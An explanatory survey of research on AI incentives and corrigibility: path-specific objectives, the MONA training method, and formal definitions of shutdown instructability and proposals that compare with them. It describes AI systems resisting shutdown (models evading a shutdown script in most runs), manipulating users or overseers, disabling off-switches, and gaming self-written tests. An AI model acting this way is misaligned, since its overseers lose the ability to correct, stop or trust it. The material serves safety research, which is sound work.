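An older concept, value of control, asks whether an agent would do better if it could set a variable itself. By that measure a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no means of doing so. Carey and his coauthors wanted a concept limited to what the agent can actually influence. A variable X has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy,

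E[U_X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative decision d. The left side is the expected utility if X took the value it would have had under d while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. In the panda example the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 2, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

The graph test checks for a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. Posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the path exists. The user's original opinions are not on such a path, because the posts come too late to change them. The test is sound because, without the path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so swapping in a different value of X makes no difference. The completeness proof uses a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so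 the utility equals the decision and changing X changes the utility.

### Rewarding the clicks that unchanged opinions would give

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this analysis into a training method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a variable, such as political opinions, delicate if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would earn if the delicate variable developed as it would have under some default action. This removes the path through opinions from the objective, so the agent no longer has an instrumental control incentive on them.

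| Posts shown | Average clicks as opinions change | Average clicks if opinions stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts, 40% click on the first | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| Five panda posts, 60% click on the first | 3.00 | 1.38 |

An ordinary recommender maximises the middle column, so it shows pandas whether 40% or 60% of users would click on the first panda post. One with a path-specific objective maximises the right-hand column, so it shows cats at 40%, but at 60% it shows pandas and changes users' opinions anyway. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

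In the simplest test of path-specific objectives, an agent can reach an ice cream faster by pushing a person off the path and into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the longer route and earns 1, although it will use the short route if the person has already fallen in for some other reason.

Their larger test used an existing simulation in which neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps the best-scoring networks replace the worst, and the path-specific objective changed how the simulation computed those scores. The researchers tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed: simulating a random recommender, applying a simple rule for natural change, and freezing preferences at their starting values.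 All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, which strengthens their preferences whether or not it has an incentive to do so.

Armstrong and Gorman had already found a deeper problem with the idea. Suppose a mobile game matches new players with experts who carry an expensive mace. A player who loses starts to overrate the mace and buys one. The designers want to remove the incentive to distort the player's ratings, so they train the system to predict purchases as if the ratings had not changed. But the player has also learned how to fight with a mace, and the two changes always occur together in the data. If the system attributes the purchase to the new skill, it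 will predict a sale even with the original ratings and keep matching players with mace-carrying experts.

Carey and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive means little if another variable can act as a proxy. Replying to the post, the researchers agreed that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect. They had changed their term from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear, which makes the claim more accurate but doesn't fix the method. One participant in the thread responded that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

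### Side effects and the boundary of the agent

Carey later defined a broader concept, the impact incentive, to cover side effects. It is present on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The graph test requires only that the variable and some utility both be downstream of the decision. If 60% of users click on the first panda post, the path-specific recommender has an impact incentive on their opinions but no instrumental control incentive.

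Designers can penalise such changes directly with an impact measure, which subtracts points as opinions move away from the baseline. This gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on opinions, because it gains by holding them in place. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the worry is that the system itself will manipulate users, because they leave users free to discover new interests. An impact measure suits designers who want the system to defend a known baseline, for instance by suppressing posts from people trying to radicalise its users.

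Both kinds of analysis depend on where the modeller draws the boundary of the agent. Carey credits an example of this to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that estimates the expected reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent maximising reward, the path from action to next state to reward gives it an instrumental control incentive on the next state. The modeller could instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is no longer on the path to utility and the incentive disappears. The program behaves identically in both cases, and Carey accepts that its influence on the next state could be just as harmful under the second description. The impact test flags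 the next state either way, but it also flags everything else downstream of the decision.

In *MONA* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind applied the instrumental control test directly. MONA trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be later. The team proved that such an agent has control incentives only on the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates them on all later states and rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but much better on held-out ones.

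The approval must not depend on the observed results of the agent's actions. The team found that multi-step schemes could return when it did. Christiano's example suggests that this happens because approval learned from results works much like a Q-learner's estimate, so the harmful behaviour can come back even though the diagram shows no path. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate the overseer.

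### Several decisions, several agents

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock with the combination 9-9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial if it sets the first to 9, but not if it sets the first to 8, because the second dial then makes no difference. He therefore distinguishes incentives that hold under every policy, some policy, every optimal policy, or some optimal policy. The single-decision tests can still rule out all four if the modeller treats the other decisions as chance events.

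Deciding which observations are worth having is harder. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives a test that settles the question for soluble diagrams, in which an analyst can optimise the decisions one at a time. The test removes useless observation arrows repeatedly, since removing one can make another useless. The question remains open for other diagrams, although Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans have proved for one class that any observation might matter. To prove this for a given observation, they must construct a model in which the agent needs it. This is difficult because the agent may be able to encode the observation in its other decisions and recover it later, so that it no longer needs the original.

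*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the diagrams to several agents who respond to one another, and represents cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as one such causal game. It presents these games as a basis for incentive tests with many agents and decisions. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes a progression from ordinary probability diagrams to influence diagrams and then to causal games. Researchers can work with the single-agent diagrams in PyCID, an open-source Python library by Fox and colleagues.

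### Can anyone draw and measure the diagram?

The graph tests show only whether an incentive is possible, so they can't distinguish a slight incentive to nudge opinions from an overwhelming one. Measuring an incentive's strength requires quantities like the 0.66 clicks in the panda example, but no experiment can show someone panda posts and leave them with the opinions of a person who saw cats. Farquhar and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, experiments can't identify path-specific effects that last more than a single step. Simulators can compute these effects, and Carroll and colleagues have shown that, under certain assumptions, a user's opinions can be inferred from long records of behaviour. Designers can measure impact more easily by comparing the overall spread of opinions under two policies, since they can test each policy separately.

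The researchers suggested that a recommender predict clicks with a model trained on only one post per user, so that earlier posts could not have affected users' responses. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post replied that this would discard most of the training data and could make the recommendations much worse.

The designer also has to know the causal graph. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer's choices determine many of the arrows, such as what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. This helps less with arrows that describe people, such as the effect of a post on someone's opinions.

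In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) respond to doubts that causal methods are practical. They consider an agent that performs well after any local change to its environment, as a good doctor would on a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. They prove that, in almost all such problems, an observer could reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to its shortfall. Designers might then extract the causal model from the agent instead of building one themselves.

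The theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment, such as classification. This excludes the cases that matter most here, which are agents with an instrumental control incentive on their surroundings, such as a recommender that changes opinions to get clicks. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof will extend to these tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) limits this hope by showing that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead need not learn how its actions change the world. MONA trains agents in this short-sighted way, so they may have no such model to extract.

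Carey adds his own objections. Real systems can't handle every change to their environment, so they may lack a full causal model. Any causal information they do contain is spread across thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read it. Even a perfect model of the kind in the theorem, which would predict the effects of interventions, might not answer counterfactual questions like the one about pandas.

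In his thesis, Carey counts only a few attempts to use incentive concepts in working systems, including a behavioural test that Ward and colleagues applied to language models. He recommends that future research start from a specific safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and use the diagrams where they help.

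## A formal definition of human control over shutdown

Carey and Everitt had already followed that advice in their work on shutdown. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) argues that researchers had treated corrigibility as an important design goal for years without defining it precisely. The conditions that Soares and his coauthors set were informal, which made it hard to compare proposals, to prove that one worked, or to explain why corrigibility was worth having. Carey led the project and proposed its formal definition, and Everitt worked out when some of the older methods satisfy it.

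### The shutdown problem as a model

The model is a causal influence diagram in which an AI makes two decisions. The first can affect the human's request, H, where H = 0 is a request to shut down. The second can affect whether the system shuts down, S, where S = 0 means that the AI and any agents it has created have stopped. S in turn affects the human's utility, U. The second decision is separate from S because an AI that has handed its work to other agents might decide to obey and still fail to stop.

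The off-switch game assumed a more or less rational human, but in this model the human can respond to the AI in any way. The model covers only a single request. Carey and Everitt argue that this captures the main difficulty, since an AI acting over time faces the same problem at each step and a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further correction.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users like the conversation (L = 1) and half don't (L = 0). If the chatbot leaves users alone, they ask it to stop exactly when they dislike it, so H = L. If it manipulates them, they ask for the opposite of what they want. The chatbot then either obeys the request or ignores it, for instance by opening a new chat window. The user's utility is

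U = S(2L − 1),

which is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking to someone who likes it, −1 if it keeps talking to someone who doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down. Zero stands for a neutral outcome, and a policy is "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least zero.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The AI is certain to shut down if the human asks. The "do" means that the modeller sets the request by hand, whatever would normally have caused it, so the AI must obey even in situations where this particular human would never have asked. This rules out the new chat window and the surviving copies.
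- **Vigilance:** H = 0 whenever E[U | observations] < E[U_S=0 | observations]. The human asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the AI continue is worse than stopping it. The AI must ensure this with probability 1. Otherwise it could obey every order but use threats, lies or silence to avoid receiving one.
- **Caution:** E[U_S=0] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down doesn't leave the human below the neutral level on average. Otherwise the AI could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would have good reason to leave it running.

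The proof that such a policy is beneficial is short. Divide the situations that the human might observe into those where continuing is worse than shutdown and those where it isn't. Where it is worse, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets exactly the utility of shutdown. In the remaining situations, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over all of them gives

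E[U] ≥ E[U_S=0] ≥ 0,

where the second inequality is the caution condition. The proof doesn't mention the AI's own goal, so the guarantee holds even if that goal is badly wrong, provided the AI's behaviour meets the conditions.

The guarantee is only a minimum, since a chatbot that always shuts itself down meets all three conditions but is useless. Humans can also be vigilant by asking for shutdown every time, though better information about the AI's plans would let them ask less often.

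### Two chatbots with the same score

The table applies the definitions to five possible chatbots, all of which are cautious because shutdown always gives the user 0.

| Policy | Average value to the user | Obedient | User vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone and obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the user alone and never stop | 0 | No | Yes |
| Manipulate the user and obey | −1/2 | Yes | No |
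| Manipulate the user and do the opposite of the request | 1/2 | No | Yes |
| Always shut down | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot that manipulates users into reversing their request, and then does the opposite of what they ask, stops exactly when they dislike it. It therefore gets the same score as the respectful chatbot. Its users count as vigilant because vigilance depends on what the AI will actually do, and this one never needs stopping.

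Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever shutdown is better for the human, whether or not the human asks. Such a policy is attractive in practice because it could act on what it has inferred about people's preferences, without the constant supervision that shutdown instructability requires. Nearly the same proof shows that a policy that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned.

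The reverse holds only in a weaker form and under extra conditions. The AI must be cautious, must control its own shutdown and must not always shut down. It must also be uncertain enough about the human's values that, whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, shutdown might be the better option. The manipulative chatbot lacks this uncertainty because it can correct for its own distortion and infer what the user wants.

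The difference between the two chatbots appears when the user changes. If users learn to see through the manipulation and ask for what they really want, the manipulative chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask. It keeps talking to people who dislike it and abandons those who like it, so its average value falls to −1/2, while the respectful chatbot's stays at 1/2. In Carey and Everitt's own example, the user comes to care only about being obeyed. The manipulative chatbot's value is then −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

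In 2020, Alexander Turner had proposed a test called non-obstruction for this kind of control. An AI passes if the human would do at least as well with it as under shutdown, even if the human had different values and behaved accordingly. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to pass. Carey and Everitt proved a version of this conjecture: a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change to the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. Caution isn't needed, because non-obstruction compares the AI only with shutdown, however bad shutdown would be.

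The proof that any lapse makes an AI obstructive relies on a hypothetical human who would lose a great deal from that lapse. For example, if an AI disobeys once in 1,000 times, a human who loses 10,000 each time it disobeys loses 10 on average. This is why the definition requires the AI to obey with probability 1.

The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance excludes someone who comes to dislike the chatbot but has stopped paying attention to it. Such a person might well need protection.

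### How the algorithms compare

With a common definition, Carey and Everitt could work out what several methods would need to meet it. Utility indifference achieves only a weak form of shutdown instructability, in which the AI obeys the requests the human actually makes but might disobey ones they would never make.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Weak shutdown instructability | Indifference keeps the human vigilant; the AI can still obey after its first decision; either request is always possible; every policy is cautious |
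| Causal indifference | Shutdown instructability | Indifference keeps the human vigilant and the AI cautious; an obedient policy exists |
| CIRL | Shutdown alignment | The AI learns the human's values exactly, knows what the human has observed and controls its own shutdown; the human never asks for shutdown needlessly |
| Constrained optimisation | Shutdown instructability | The AI can tell which policies are obedient, vigilant and cautious; at least one policy is all three |

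Jessica Taylor proposed causal indifference in 2016. The AI maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)],

where R_N is its ordinary reward and R_S is a reward that penalises failing to shut down. It plans for both requests as if someone outside the model had chosen them, so it gains nothing by making either more likely. In the terms of Carey's earlier work, this is a path-specific objective that ignores the path from the AI's first decision to the human's request. A utility-indifferent AI makes its first decision as if no shutdown request will come, so it may build other agents that can't be stopped. A causally indifferent AI has a reason to keep them under control.

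Neither method gives the AI a reason to keep the human informed. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, manipulation brings the AI some extra reward and sometimes prevents a human who wants shutdown from asking for it. Both kinds of AI manipulate the human and then obey the distorted request. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown.

A CIRL agent fails when its model of the human is wrong. In another counterexample, an operator wants one of three actions and reports which one. Manipulating the operator might shift the report by one place or have no effect. A CIRL agent manipulates the operator, then interprets the report according to whichever outcome it considers more likely. This earns more than 2/3 if the agent is right, but −2/3 if it is wrong. An AI that leaves the operator alone and follows the report earns 2/3 in both cases. As in Carey's 2018 games, the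 agent fails because of a mistaken belief, but here the belief is about how the human responds to manipulation.

Carey and Everitt's new method, constrained optimisation, lets the AI maximise any reward, but only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. If any such policy exists, the method returns one, so the proof follows immediately from the definition. The hard part is giving the AI a way to recognise these policies.

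A rival view is that corrigibility should be an AI's sole objective rather than a constraint. According to a podcast summary by Robert Wilbin, the researcher Max Harms wants to train AI this way because any other goal gives it reasons to resist shutdown. Constrained optimisation leaves those reasons in place and relies on the constraints having no gaps.

### Does the method need to know human values already?

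Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility. Designers can't run constrained optimisation as stated unless they can write that utility down, and if they could, they could instead build an AI that maximised it directly and had little need for instructions. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and accept that an algorithm that needs the human's utility function as an input is not a satisfactory solution. Corrigibility is supposed to protect people from errors in that function.

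They hope that existing methods can approximate the conditions without full knowledge of human values. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human, or designers could train the AI to explain what its plan would do. Indifference methods could remove some incentives to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. One such penalty, attainable utility preservation, discourages actions that change how well the AI could pursue a range of other goals.

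These suggestions weaken the objection, because people can often recognise deception or irreversible damage without a complete theory of what they value. But none of the methods comes with a proof that it ensures vigilance with probability 1, and Carey and Everitt expect some to fall short. They don't say how close to certainty is enough. For now, the definition is more useful for stating what a safety method must achieve than for building one.

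Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it requires a clear idea of what shutdown is. Pulling the plug works for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network and useless if the AI has delegated its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say the system would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to people. A real system's designers would have to decide which programs, contractors and unfinished jobs a shutdown must cover.

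The definition also permits some manipulation. An AI can't mislead the human into leaving it on when shutdown would be better, but it can influence their mood, their preferences or their instructions about other things if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt's example is an AI that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. It could also manipulate someone into being vigilant. Soares and his coauthors, by contrast, wanted a system that doesn't try to manipulate its programmers at all.

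Carey and Everitt based their definition on the AI's behaviour instead of its intentions, partly because testers can observe behaviour without access to the AI's internal workings. But a test result would apply only to the particular human and interaction tested, since an AI that keeps an expert vigilant might easily mislead a child.

### Later formal proposals

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a simpler definition, under which an AI is safe if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. It describes shutdown instructability as "stronger and more nuanced", because the simpler definition lets an AI resist shutdown for a while, or influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it stops later. The simpler definition can include caution by counting only harmless shutdowns as safe.

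Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims to offer the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Its AI has five goals in strict order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify violating a safety goal.

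Nayebi proves that this AI is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense. But the AI could still do harm if the human approves bad actions, so Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and uses Carey and Everitt's theorem to show that the human benefits. One of Nayebi's criticisms is that work based on causal diagrams requires an explicit account of human utility. Nayebi's AI can be obedient without one, but the proof that it benefits people relies on a vigilance condition that also refers to human utility, which weakens the criticism.

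Another of Nayebi's theorems allows for errors in the goals and in planning, and sets an upper limit on the probability of failure that grows in proportion to the size of those errors. That is more realistic than requiring perfection, but the limit is useful only when the errors are small. If a programmer reversed the sign of the goal of waiting for approval, an error much like the one in Carey's 2018 game, this limit would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. Nayebi also says that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

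Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes how an existing goal scores actions. The AI can freely reject any update to its goal, including a shutdown order. Each action's score is the value it would have under the original goal if the AI rejected updates, plus a small bonus if the AI actually accepts them. The AI considers only this immediate score.

Suppose a plan is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch first would reduce that value by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. The AI scores 10 for carrying out the plan and rejecting updates, 9.1 for unplugging the switch and accepting updates, and 10.1 for leaving the switch alone and accepting updates. It therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts updates. Hudson proves that, until someone sends an update, the AI performs as well as it would have under the original goal.

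Hudson says the method addresses only obedience and leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. It also doesn't discourage the AI from blocking updates in ways that don't lower its score, so designers must ensure that interference does lower it. Carey's 2018 example of an AI that gains 0.01 by reusing the button's parts is harder to deal with. The transformed AI would dismantle the button too, because doing so scores 10.11. It would still count as corrigible under Hudson's definition, since it would do the same if nobody could change its goal, but the human would have lost the button.

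Hudson tested the method in two small grid simulations. In the first, an agent could disable both legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals on its way to a goal. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate ones. Agents trained in other ways almost never did this. In the second, the agent had to accept a new goal while picking fruit. The transformation again did best, but a large reward for accepting updates also worked well.

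Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets different requirements: the AI must shut down when someone presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement rules out Carey and Everitt's always-off chatbot, and the ban on causing the press rules out some manipulation that they allow. Thornley's theorems show that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between courses of action that last different lengths of time.

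Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this remedy can make an agent do much less good, because it chooses at random between a short task and a longer one even when the longer one is far more beneficial. Thorstad also doubts that the theorems show catastrophe is hard to prevent. An AI that would rather keep working might still stop when asked, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about what people want. This reply depends on the AI drawing the right conclusion from the request, which Carey's faulty agent in the 2018 games could not do. Thorstad is concerned only with shutdown requests that would avert an existential catastrophe, and for that purpose Carey and Everitt's requirement of perfect vigilance in every situation may be stricter than necessary.

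Researchers have begun to test obedience in real systems. As Thorstad recounts, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that confusion about the instructions caused much of it.

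Newer systems have overtaken these models, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test. Such tests measure whether an agent obeys requests that people actually make, which is closest to Carey and Everitt's weak form. To measure vigilance, researchers would also have to check whether the agent's supervisors knew enough to ask it to stop.
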